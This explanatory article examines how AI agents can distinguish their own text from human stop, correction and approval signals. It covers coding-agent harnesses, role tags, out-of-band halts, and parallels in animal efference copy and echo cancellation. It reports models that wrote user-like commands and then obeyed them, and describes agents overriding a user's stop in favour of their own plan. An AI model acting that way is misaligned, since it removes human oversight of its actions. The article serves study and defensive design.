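# How an AI agent can tell its own outputs from human stop, correction and override signals

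## What does an agent have to tell apart, and how do human signals reach it?

An AI agent observes its situation, chooses an action, observes the result and then chooses again. Most agents today pair a language model, which produces text, with an ordinary program that carries out what the text requests, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. People who use agents need to be able to stop them, correct them, approve a step or replace it with another. These human signals often reach the model as text, in the same stream as the model's own output. So when the word "stop" appears in that stream, the agent has to work out whether a person issued it or the model wrote it.

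### One stream, with labels

This arrangement is easiest to see in coding agents, because their makers publish manuals and sometimes source code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex adds the user's request to a longer text, the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model. Software turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. The model either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or ends the cycle by writing a final answer to the user. If it requests a tool call, Codex runs the command, adds its output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

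The program that does all this around the model is called the harness, and the text it assembles is called the context. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the context keeps growing. After a few rounds it holds the user's request, the model's reasoning, the commands the model issued, the output of those commands and the model's earlier replies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) stresses how odd this mixture is by human standards. People can tell their own thoughts from other people's speech because speech comes in through the ears, whereas a language model receives everything through one channel, as a single string.

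Role tags are markers in the string that assign each stretch to the system, the user, the model (under the name "assistant") or a tool. Many formats also have a separate tag for the model's private reasoning. *Edward James Young's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, shows the format of the Qwen 3 models, in which a special marker and the role's name open each stretch and another marker closes it. Without the markers, the model would receive a system instruction, a greeting and a reply run together, with little to show that they were a conversation. Users of a hosted model normally can't forge a tag by typing it, because the provider's software converts what they type into ordinary characters.

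The tags indicate authority as well as authorship. Bolin gives the order of priority for OpenAI's prompts as system, developer, user, assistant, which puts the model's own words last. But Ye and colleagues say that a model largely trusts its earlier reasoning without rechecking it, because reasoning would be pointless if the model had to work out every conclusion again. Text that passes for the model's own reasoning can therefore have more influence than its official rank suggests.

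A user tag also doesn't guarantee that the text came from the user. Before the first human message, Codex inserts user-tagged text that describes the working directory, and often adds more from instruction files. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the developer kit for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a single message type called UserMessage for both tool results and anything a person sends during the run. Claude Code can also have the same model draft the user's next message. It shows the draft in grey, and the user accepts it with Tab and sends it with Enter. The user has then decided to send a message that the model wrote. For a stop or an approval, that decision matters more than the wording, so the agent mainly needs to know who issued a signal, and only sometimes who composed it.

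### Three ways to intervene

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using means the agent cannot tamper with. Current products offer roughly three ways to do this, which differ in how much the model itself has to do.

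The simplest human signal is a message added to the context. A Claude Code user can type while the agent is working, but pressing Enter does not interrupt the work. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the harness queues the message and, if tools are running, passes it to the model as soon as those calls finish. A deletion already under way will therefore finish before the model reads the objection. The message then has an effect only if the model finds it among the command output, recognises it as the user's and acts on it. A person can also correct an agent without a message, by editing a file directly. Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file that the model read earlier has changed on disk.

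The second route is an override, in which someone replaces the action the model chose. The harness can apply an override after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. Anthropic lets developers install hooks, small programs that inspect, alter or block a call at this point. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, where a person can approve, edit or reject each call. Both methods work without the model's cooperation.

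The agent still has to interpret what it reads after a person intervenes. When Claude Code refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes a function that lets an outside client answer a paused call and packs the answer as a tool response. If a person is behind that client, their decision appears where the model usually finds machine output. An edited call is even harder to interpret if the history keeps the original command and the harness appends the result of the edited one, because the model then reads a result next to a command that did not produce it.

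The third route is a halt from outside. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for its next instruction, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A program that controls the agent can call a function with the same purpose. The signal goes to the harness and the model never reads it, so the model cannot misread it. Engineers call this out-of-band delivery, as opposed to in-band delivery inside the stream. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. They point to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

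A halt ends the process but does not undo its effects, so Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting them where necessary. A command that Claude Code has moved to the background can keep running after the turn that started it ends. Pressing Esc also immediately sends any messages the user had queued, so the agent may next read an instruction the user typed before changing their mind.

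### After the stop key

A halted agent usually gets another instruction eventually, and the model then rereads the history. The harness determines whether that history includes the stop. Until a change in January 2026, Codex notified the user's interface that a turn had ended early but did not record this where the model could see it. As Graika, jif-oai and Traut explain in *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, the model could not tell at the next request that anyone had aborted the earlier work, so it might resume or repeat it. In one of their examples, an agent opens the same pull request (a proposal to merge code) a second time.

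Their repair adds a hidden message to the history under the user tag. The message opens with a tag named "turn_aborted" and gives the turn's identifier and the reason. It then includes a notice that the user interrupted the previous turn, an instruction not to continue or repeat that work unless the user explicitly asks, and a warning that aborted commands may have partly run. A test in the same change starts a 60-second command, interrupts it, sends a follow-up request and checks that the model receives the marker. Codex also keeps the marker when it shortens a long history.

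So when the user presses the key, the model receives a paragraph about the user that the harness wrote and sent under the user role. According to a comment in the code, such messages "are not user intent", although they have the same role as real user messages. The harness tells the two apart by their opening characters, so it would misclassify a message that a user pasted in with the same opening. Logged Claude Code sessions contain a similar line under the user role, reporting that the user interrupted the request.

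An aborted turn isn't always caused by a person. A later change to Codex, *abort turns when rollout budgets expire* (rka-oai, 2026), ends turns through the same internal result when the agent has used up its token budget.

Harnesses can also tell a model that it was interrupted when it wasn't. Users of the code editor Cursor complained in 2026 that it sent the model a message after every reply: "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off." One user's thread, *Cursor automatically injects "Your previous response was interrupted" after every response*, described an endless cycle in which the model answered each message and the editor then sent another. In a second thread, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor sometimes added the message after replies that had finished normally. The model was therefore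 told to continue when nobody had asked it to, whereas in the old Codex a real stop left no trace for the model.

### The same sentence in three places

Suppose a user has asked a coding agent to clear old data files out of a shared folder. An hour into the session, the sentence "Stop, leave the files alone" stands in the agent's context three times:

1. **The message.** The user typed it a moment ago, on seeing which files the agent was about to delete.
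2. **The plan.** The agent wrote it in its own list of steps, as what to do if a backup turns out to be missing.
3. **The file.** The agent wrote it an hour ago in a notes file, after finding one subfolder locked. It has just reopened the notes, so the sentence comes back as the output of a file-reading tool.

The agent should respond differently to each of the three, even though the words are identical. It should halt immediately in response to the message. Under the plan, it should halt only if a backup is missing, and it may revise the plan if it finds a better one. The file records a judgement about one subfolder, and that judgement may be out of date.

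Accurate tags would separate the message from the plan, since the message carries the user tag and the plan carries the assistant or reasoning tag. They would help less with the file, because a tool tag usually marks material from the outside world, and the agent wrote this file itself. To know that, the agent would need a record of having written the file or a way to recognise its own writing.

The case is harder if the user gave the order an hour ago and the agent copied it into its notes. The agent still wrote the file, but the order is the user's and may still be in force. This happens routinely in long sessions. When Claude Code runs short of context space, it replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A human order may then survive only as a paraphrase in the summary, and an agent that ignored everything it had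 written would ignore the order too.

### Two errors with opposite costs

An agent can mistake its own output for a human signal, or a human signal for its own output. Which mistake is worse depends on the instruction in the signal.

If the agent mistakes a stop in its own plan for an order from the user, it halts for no reason, and the user loses some time and has to tell it to continue. This usually does little harm, though halting halfway through moving a database can do damage. If the agent mistakes the user's order to stop for a line of its own plan, it may weigh the order against its other plans, decide that the backups are fine and delete the files, possibly for good.

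With an approval, such as "Yes, delete them", the worse mistake is instead for the agent to take its own words for the user's. It then acts without any human decision. Ye and colleagues describe Claude models that wrote text resembling a user's command and then obeyed it. An agent that mistakes a real approval for its own text will ask again, which wastes a little of the user's attention. Repeated requests can still do harm, since Bengio and colleagues report that people who see too many confirmation prompts begin to approve them without looking.

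An agent therefore can't safely attribute every doubtful sentence to the same source. If it attributes them all to the user, it will respect stops but also treat its own words as permission, while attributing them all to itself will make it ask before acting but ignore the user's stops. A better rule is to treat a doubtful stop as human and a doubtful approval as the agent's own, since both choices lead to less action. This rule doesn't settle corrections such as "leave these files and delete the copies instead", which combine a stop and a permission. If the agent is unsure who wrote that sentence, it can safely leave the files alone but should ask before deleting the copies.

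### Noticing, attributing, complying

If the agent deletes the files after the user's message, the deletion alone does not show what went wrong. The model may not have seen the message, because it was still in the queue or buried in thousands of lines of command output. The model may have read the message but mistaken it for part of its own plan. Or it may have recognized that the user had said stop and continued anyway. The first failure calls for faster or more prominent delivery, the second for better evidence of the message's source, and the third for training or a mechanism that works even if the model does not comply.

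Success is just as ambiguous, because an agent that mistakes the user's order for a step in its own plan may still stop. An observer who looks only at its behaviour would not notice the mistake until the agent found a reason to change its plan. To separate the three abilities, an experimenter has to test at least whether the agent can report that the order is there, whom it names as the source, and what it does next.

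An outside halt works when the user presses the key, even if the model has none of these abilities. The model needs all of them on the next turn, when it has to find the harness's marker in the history, understand that it stands for something the user did, and leave the interrupted work alone.

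## How do animals and audio systems cancel signals they cause themselves?

Animals also receive their own output and outside events through the same channel. When a person's eyes move, the image of a still room slides across the retina just as it would if the eyes were still and the room moved, yet the person sees the room at rest. Since 1950 biologists have explained this with a mechanism that resembles one engineers build into speakerphones. The system keeps a copy of what it emits, predicts what will come back, and subtracts that prediction from what it receives, so whatever is left should come from outside.

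### Command, copy and subtraction

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), two German researchers, set out the principle in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*. They called the sensory input that an animal causes by its own action reafference, and all other input exafference. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps an internal copy, the efference copy, and this copy stands for the input that the movement should produce. As Hoffmann (2018) summarises the principle in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, the copy and the reafference cancel each other, so that only the exafference goes on to perception:

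remainder = (self-caused input + outside input) − predicted self-caused input

If the prediction is exact, the remainder equals the outside input. Any error in the prediction is also left in the remainder, and the animal will respond to it as if it came from outside.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea on flies. A fly turns to follow when its surroundings move, a reflex that keeps its view steady. When the fly turns by itself, its eyes receive the same kind of motion, but the reflex doesn't start. To find out whether the fly switches the reflex off while it moves, the two researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed left and right in the visual motion. Once the fly made a movement of its own, in either direction, it kept circling (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*). If the reflex had been switched off, the fly would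 have had no reason to circle.

Subtracting the predicted motion from the motion the fly sees explains the circling. Suppose a turn to the left normally makes the view slide 1 unit to the right. In an intact fly, the prediction and the input are both 1, so subtraction leaves 0. With the head rotated, the view slides to the left instead, so the input is −1 and subtraction leaves −2. This signal is twice the real motion, and the fly follows it by turning further left, which produces more of the same motion.

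Also in 1950, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry found similar circling in a fish with one eye rotated and the other covered. He coined the term "corollary discharge", which many writers treat as a synonym for efference copy. Fukutomi and Carlson define a corollary discharge as any signal about the timing of a motor command that affects how the brain processes sensation. For them, an efference copy is the special case that subtracts the expected input. The distinction matters in practice because a nervous system can also use its commands as a cue to block sensory input.

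### A cricket that blocks and a fish that subtracts

A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. The song exceeds 100 decibels at the source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs. In *A corollary discharge maintains auditory sensitivity during sound production* and related papers, Poulet and Hedwig recorded from single auditory neurons while crickets sang. These neurons fired less in response to the cricket's own song than to 100-decibel pulses played to a resting cricket. This difference alone did not prove that an internal signal was suppressing the neurons, because wing movement also produces sensory feedback.

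Poulet and Hedwig therefore removed one forewing, so the cricket made its singing movements silently. Inhibition still reached the auditory neurons in time with the wing movements. The researchers then cut all the motor and sensory nerves except the auditory ones. The wings could no longer move or send sensory signals, but the nervous system kept issuing commands for the song, and the inhibition kept time with them. In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, Poulet and Hedwig traced the inhibition to a single neuron. Activating this neuron suppressed the auditory neurons, and silencing it during singing removed the inhibition.

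The cricket turns its hearing down whenever it makes a sound, so it does not need to predict what its song will sound like. This protects its hearing from the loud song, but it also dampens the response to any outside sound that arrives at the same instant. African electric fish called mormyrids do something comparable when they listen for the electric pulses of other fish. Fukutomi and Carlson describe recordings in which a region of the midbrain stopped responding to any electrical stimulus that arrived in a narrow window just after the fish's own pulse command. Such a block would work poorly for stop signals, because any that arrived inside the window would be lost.

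The fish also have a second electric sense, which detects the weak fields of worms and insects. Its receptors respond to the fish's own pulse for about 100 milliseconds, so blocking their signals after each pulse would make the fish miss prey for long stretches. To find out what happens instead, the neuroscientist Curtis Bell paralysed a fish with curare. This silenced its pulses, but an electrode near the tail still picked up the brain's commands to produce them. Bell's apparatus delivered an artificial electric pulse every time a command occurred.

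At first the neurons responded to the artificial pulse with long, complicated changes in firing. The response shrank markedly over several minutes of repetition. Bell then switched off the artificial pulse and recorded the response to the command alone. Before the training, the command had produced no response, but now it produced one that looked like the original turned upside down. The brain had learnt a "negative image" of the expected input and was adding it to whatever came in. The negative image became visible because there was no pulse left to cancel, and it faded with time.

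Unlike the cricket's block, this method lets the fish detect outside signals during its own pulse. Its weakness is that a learned canceller removes whatever regularly follows an action, which is usually, but not always, something the action caused. In Bell's experiment, the fish cancelled an artificial pulse from the experimenter's machine because the pulse always followed the fish's command. A learned canceller would also remove a person's responses if they reliably followed the same action in the same way.

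### Tickling and delay

The best-known evidence in people is that they can't tickle themselves very well. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) asked participants to move a robot arm with the left hand while a second robot turned the movement into a touch on the right palm. Participants rated this touch as less tickly and less intense than one the robot produced without them. The researchers then delayed the second robot or changed the direction of its movement relative to the hand's. The longer the delay and the larger the change, the more the touch tickled. Participants were still causing every touch, but it no longer came when and where their brains predicted.

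People can relearn when to expect a touch they cause themselves. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* describes an experiment in which 30 participants tapped a sensor with the right index finger and received a tap on the left one. In each test trial, they judged whether this tap, always of 2 newtons, felt stronger or weaker than a later tap of varying strength. After 500 practice taps without delay, the immediate tap felt weaker than it was, while a tap delayed by 100 milliseconds did not. After 500 practice taps with the delay, this weakening was much smaller for the immediate tap, and the delayed tap felt somewhat weaker than before. In two further groups of 15, the change for the delayed tap was measurable after only 50 practice taps.

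The same work included a tickling test with another 30 participants. Before practising with a delay, they judged a touch delayed by 150 milliseconds as more ticklish than an immediate one in 73% of comparisons on average. After practice, this fell to 65%. The change is small and the statistical evidence for it is weak (p = 0.046), but it is in the same direction as the tapping results. As in Bell's fish, the nervous system seems to treat a signal as self-caused when similar signals have recently followed its actions at the same delay.

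### Does the brain cancel what it expects?

Press, Thomas and Yon (2023), in *Cancelling cancellation?*, question whether the brain cancels the expected results of its actions. They argue that simpler processes, which affect perception without tracking what is likely to happen, could produce some of the benefits usually credited to cancellation. Other benefits may require predictions, but those predictions need not make the expected input fainter. On a related view, expectations sharpen the signals that match them, and the attenuation in touch experiments would then be a side effect of both hands feeling something at once.

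Job and Kilteni (2023) directly tested the rival accounts in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*. Their 30 participants moved the right index finger towards the left one and either tapped a sensor above it or stopped before touching anything. The left finger received a tap in both cases, and also in a baseline condition in which the participants kept still. The tap felt weaker than in the baseline when participants touched the sensor, but no different from the baseline when they stopped short. According to the sharpening account, it should have felt stronger when they stopped short.

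An earlier experiment had found such an enhancement, but people in its comparison condition had to prepare a movement and then hold it back. Preparing a movement can itself dull touch, so an ordinary tap would seem stronger by comparison. Job and Kilteni's second experiment supported this explanation. Their third found attenuation whether or not the hands met. That seems inconsistent with the first experiment's result, unless expecting contact matters more than the contact itself.

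Force-matching experiments are good evidence that people feel self-made touch less, but they don't show that the brain removes the sensation. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which people feel a force on one finger and then reproduce it by pressing with the other hand. They typically press too hard, because their own push feels weaker than it is. They come much closer when they use a slider that controls a motor.

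The excess would be the same for gentle and strong forces if the brain subtracted a fixed amount from the sensation, but would grow with the force if the brain divided the sensation by some factor. Division fitted the data far better. Division makes a touch fainter but never removes it, so the person can still feel and use it. The mechanism is still debated, and *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* (2025) offers a statistical explanation instead.

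An agent that has to decide who wrote "stop" doesn't need much of this dispute to be settled. It needs to know when an input is its own, and it can know this without perceiving the input any less clearly. Press and colleagues likewise think that explanations of how people control their actions and come to feel responsible for them can remain largely intact if the idea of cancellation is abandoned.

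### Echo cancellation, one step at a time

Audio engineers build cancellation into speakerphones. A speakerphone plays the distant caller's voice through a loudspeaker, and its microphone picks up both that voice and the voice of the person in the room. Without cancellation, the caller would hear their own voice come back. An acoustic echo canceller subtracts the loudspeaker's part from the microphone signal.

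An echo canceller has an exact record, called the reference signal, of every value sent to the loudspeaker. It has no such record of how the room changes the sound. Walls and furniture reflect many copies, each weakened and delayed by a different amount, and the pattern changes when somebody moves the device, so the canceller has to estimate it while running.

A standard way to learn it is the normalised least-mean-squares method. Digital audio consists of samples, numbers that give the sound's value at successive instants. At step n, let **x**(n) be the list of the most recent emitted samples and d(n) the sample from the microphone. The canceller keeps a list of weights **w**(n), its current estimates of how strongly each emitted sample returns. It computes the remainder e(n) and then corrects the weights:

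e(n) = d(n) − **w**(n)·**x**(n)

**w**(n+1) = **w**(n) + μ e(n) **x**(n) / (‖**x**(n)‖² + ε)

The product **w**(n)·**x**(n) multiplies each emitted sample by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the predicted echo. The device passes on the remainder as the voice in the room. The second line moves each weight in the direction that would have made the remainder smaller. The step size μ sets how far each weight moves, and dividing by the energy of the recent samples, ‖**x**(n)‖², keeps loud passages from causing larger corrections than quiet ones. The small constant ε prevents division by zero during silence. At 16,000 samples per second, a quarter-second echo needs 4,000 weights.

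An example with one weight shows how this can fail. Suppose the echo returns at 0.6 of the emitted strength, the canceller's estimate is 0.5, the emitted sample is 1 and the step size is 0.5, with ε left out. If the user is silent, the microphone receives 0.6 and the canceller subtracts 0.5. The remaining 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55, closer to the true 0.6.

Now the user speaks, adding 0.4. The microphone receives 1.0 and the remainder is 0.5. This contains all of the user's speech and 0.1 of uncancelled echo, so for the moment the listener is well served. But the update treats the whole remainder as a mistake in the estimate. It adds 0.5 × 0.5 and arrives at 0.75, which is further from 0.6 than the estimate it started with. If the emitted sample had been −1 instead, the same speech would have pushed the estimate the other way:

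| Emitted | User's speech | Microphone | Predicted echo | Remainder | New estimate (truth: 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Ordinary speech has no fixed relation to what the loudspeaker plays, so it pushes the estimate both up and down. If the user's 0.4 accompanied every emitted 1, the estimate would rise towards 1.0, and once it got there the canceller would remove the user's voice entirely. Bell's fish learnt to ignore an outside pulse in the same way.

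Engineers call simultaneous speech double-talk, and practical cancellers try to detect it. When they do, they keep subtracting the estimated echo but stop correcting their weights. One simple detector compares the loudness of the microphone signal with that of the emitted signal. If the designers know that the echo never exceeds 0.8 of the emitted strength, a microphone sample of 1.0 when the emitted sample is 1 must include another source, so the estimate should stay at 0.5.

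The same detector would miss a user who added only 0.1, since 0.7 is within the range of an echo. If someone moved the phone against a wall and the echo rose to 0.9, the detector would classify the louder echo as speech and stop the canceller from learning when it most needed to. So the canceller must detect, at least roughly, whether someone else is speaking before it can safely learn to separate the voices. The subtraction works as well as it does because the reference is exact and the echo is close to a weighted sum of delayed copies of it. An agent reading back its own text seldom meets these conditions.

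### Voice models that listen while they speak

Many voice assistants take turns with the user, and while speaking they only have to detect that someone has interrupted. A full-duplex voice model takes in sound and produces speech at the same time, so it has to determine continuously whether a sound is the user cutting in, the user murmuring agreement, a noise in the room or its own voice.

One design gives the model two parallel streams of audio tokens, one for its own speech and one for the microphone. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses this design. The streams serve the same purpose as role tags in a text conversation and have a similar limit, because the stream assigned to the user can also contain the model's words. This happens when the model's speech plays through a loudspeaker and the microphone picks it up. With headphones, the microphone picks up only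 the user and the room. A canceller must remove the echo before it reaches the model, or training must include enough echo for the model to learn to ignore it.

If neither works, the model treats its own speech as an interruption and stops talking. If it ignored everything that resembled its own voice, it could miss real interruptions, particularly when users repeat its words back to it ("Delete the folder?" "Delete the folder? No!"). A test of interruption must therefore measure both how often the model stops for its own echo and how often it talks over a user. The test must use a loudspeaker in a room, because clean recordings on separate channels would leave out the echo.

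### The robot that obeyed itself

*Who's Talking?* (Brody, Perlis and Shamwell, 2015) describes a laboratory robot called Alice that responded to its own speech. Alice was programmed to respond to any utterance containing "Julia", the name of another robot, by finding and pointing at Julia and saying "I see Julia and I am pointing at her". Sometimes Alice did this correctly, then did it again a few seconds later and kept repeating it. The microphone had picked up Alice's own sentence, which contained the trigger word, and the program had treated it as a new command.

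Brody and colleagues wanted the robot, Alice, to use an efference copy instead of attaching an identifying tag to its actions, because a tag "can be misplaced, or misread, or copied". When Alice begins to speak, it records this in its working memory, and the program continuously compares the sound at the microphone with the sound it is sending out. If the two match, Alice is hearing itself. If it hears "Julia" while silent, somebody else said the word.

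To recognize its own speech, Alice has to check whether it is producing the sound now. A record of its past utterances would not be enough, because a person may later say a sentence that Alice once said, and Alice should then respond. A coding agent faces the same situation if it reads "Stop, leave the files alone" in a user's message an hour after writing those words itself.

To test whether such matching could work despite noise, Brody and colleagues generated four sentences with a speech synthesiser, played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone. They then compared each recording with the original sound file of the first sentence, "Hello, human. I'm very pleased to meet you." The second sentence differed only in having "cheesed" in place of "pleased". The third was a shorter greeting to somebody called Hugh, and the fourth shared no words with the first.

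The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone had changed the sound, so no recording matched the file well, not even the recording of the first sentence. The first two recordings still scored clearly higher than the others, which had almost identical low scores. The test could therefore reject sentences that differed a good deal from what Alice was saying, but the "cheesed" recording scored higher than the true echo.

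The test used only one original and four recordings, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen. But a threshold low enough to accept the real echo would also have accepted the near-copy. Brody and colleagues consider that tolerable because people often mishear their own speech too. It is harder to tolerate for commands, where one word can reverse the meaning. If Alice said "I will now move the arm" and a person said "I will not move the arm" over it, a comparison of overall sound might well attribute both to Alice.

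Matching is also cruder than echo cancellation because it assigns a whole utterance to one speaker. When a user interrupts the device, the microphone picks up both voices, and a canceller can remove the device's voice and pass on what the user said.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

A canceller that learns from experience has to learn from input that already mixes its own effects with outside events. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, call the usual workarounds crude. One is to assume that the agent causes whatever it can predict. This fails for gravity, which is perfectly predictable but which no agent causes. The assumption does fit von Holst's illustration of reafference, which compares a branch shaken by a person with one shaken by the wind, because people find the wind harder to predict.

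Another solution is to train the agent without outside disturbances. An earlier project taught a walking robot on flat ground to predict the results of its movements, then used its prediction errors to keep it balanced on slopes. This worked, but the robot's model treated Earth's gravity as an effect of walking. Wilkins and Stathis remark that the robot would fail to keep its balance on Mars.

Their own method compares what follows an action with what would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Write x for the current observation, X′ for the next one, a for the action and ∅ for doing nothing. The self-caused effect of the action is then

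δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The effect depends on the situation. In their example an agent tries to step forward into a space that may be occupied. If the space is free, the action changes the agent's position by 1, and if it is occupied, by 0. Were the space free half the time, the average over all situations would be 0.5, a step that the agent never takes.

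An agent can't both act and refrain at the same moment, so a neural network has to estimate the outcome of the option not taken. The agent tries various actions, including doing nothing, and the network learns to predict how much the observation will change after each. To separate the agent's part of a particular change from the part caused by something else, the program runs the network twice. The prediction for doing nothing is the outside part, and subtracting it from the prediction for the actual action gives the agent's part.

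Wilkins and Stathis tried this in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole by moving left or right, and doing nothing means applying no force. The network recovered the effect of each push separately from the constant effect of gravity, which the walking robot's model had combined. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road among moving cars. Using only the screen images, the network attributed the chicken's movement to the agent and the cars' movement to outside causes, although nobody had specified which pixels were the chicken.

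The hardest environment, Artificial Ape, imitates experiments in which researchers put an ape on a rotating platform. The agent can turn its view, the platform can turn the agent, and both shift the whole image in much the same way. When the two turned in opposite directions, their effects on the image nearly cancelled, but the network still estimated a turn by the agent and an opposite turn by the platform. The platform's colour helped, because it indicated which way the platform was about to rotate. The paper presents all these results as curves and images, so readers can see the separation but can't compare its accuracy with another method's.

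The method faces objections even in simulation. Earlier researchers had argued that doing nothing also has effects, as when a chicken stands still in the road and gets run over. Wilkins and Stathis reply that such effects belong to the environment, because doing nothing is the baseline. That makes the arithmetic consistent, but it also means that an agent can never cause anything by omission. The method also covers only the next observation, and Wilkins and Stathis leave delayed effects to future work.

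The method assumes that outside influences would be the same whatever the agent did. Human signals can break that assumption, as when a user types "stop" because the agent has started deleting files. The user would have typed nothing if the agent had done nothing, so the formula counts the order as an effect of the agent's own action. This is causally correct, because the deletion did provoke the order, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to know who decided to give the order.

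Rare orders cause a different problem. If a user gives an order without warning in one step out of a hundred, the network learns an average that barely reflects it, so when an order does come, most of it falls outside both estimates. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's scheme would pass on this unpredicted part as a signal from the world, whereas Wilkins and Stathis's training treats it as model error to be minimized.

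## Why can an agent not subtract its own outputs from what it observes?

A speakerphone can subtract its own sound because it has an exact record of what it played, the room changes that sound in a fairly stable way, and the person in the room doesn't time their words to match the loudspeaker. An agent built on a language model doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. Engineers can largely supply the missing record, but the changing path from output to input is harder to handle. Even if they solved both problems, subtraction would still fail because people react to the agent.

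### The record of what the agent wrote

A harness can save every token of the model's output, and such a log is as exact as a speakerphone's reference signal. But the harness has to save the tokens as the model produces them. If a sentence turns up in a notes file and no log shows whether the agent wrote it, running the model again on the same context usually won't reproduce the sentence, even if the agent did write it. Models normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution.

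A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a Qwen 3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in 8.

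The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digits can change which one the model writes, and everything after it then continues from a different text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation. Sending requests one at a time removes this cause, but *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that the output can still change when the server reuses stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. With that reuse switched off, the runs repeated token for token.

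An agent's output can, in principle, be regenerated exactly. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *CoRun* (2026) does the same for random draws that start from a fixed seed, the number used to start the random generator. For each of three models, 32 prompts gave the same tokens alone and in a batch, though the test stopped after 8 tokens per prompt and an agent's session can run to many thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) also point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed can't keep a web page or database row from changing. Saving an agent's output is therefore a more reliable way to keep a record than regenerating it later, which depends on too many things staying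 the same.

Saving the log also doesn't make it available to the model. In Bell's electric fish, the copy of the command reached the brain by a different route from the receptor signals. A language model reads only its context, which is the text whose authorship is in doubt. If the harness has shortened that context, or somebody has inserted text into the model's own turn, the model has no second copy to compare it with.

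### What the environment does to the output

Even a complete log covers only half of what a canceller needs. Hydari and Iqbal write the observation that an agent gets back as

O = ℰ(A; E)

where A is the agent's action, E is the state of its environment at that moment, and ℰ stands for whatever turns the two into a result. The log contains A. To predict O, and so to know what to subtract, the agent would also need E, including everything other people and programs have changed since it last looked.

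Suppose the agent deletes 40 of the 100 files in a folder, then lists what remains and finds 61 files instead of 60. One deletion may have failed, a backup program may have restored a file, or a colleague may have put one back because they needed it. Only the colleague's action is a human correction, and the agent can't identify it by subtracting its own deletions, because the result is one extra file in all three cases.

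Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem constantly. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, describe the screen as changing both in response to the agent's actions and by itself. They cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between looking and acting on OSWorld, a set of desktop test tasks. They also cite an earlier finding that a pop-up arriving in that gap can lower task success by 47%. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, include messages and other actors in the agent's workspace, alongside its files and applications. A canceller would need to model all of these, and they change often.

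When an agent reopens a file it wrote, some lines may be its own, some a person's, and some its own with a person's edits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. About 59% of the agents' code survived into the versions the users saved. The agents rewrote some of the rest, and the users changed or deleted the remainder.

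Something close to subtraction does work here if the harness has saved every version the agent wrote. It can compare the current file with the last saved version and keep only the lines that changed. But the comparison doesn't show who changed them. It could have been a person, another agent, or a program that formats code. The fly in von Holst and Mittelstaedt's experiment only had to separate its own motion from everything else, whereas an agent looking for a human signal also has to work out which of the remaining changes came from a person.

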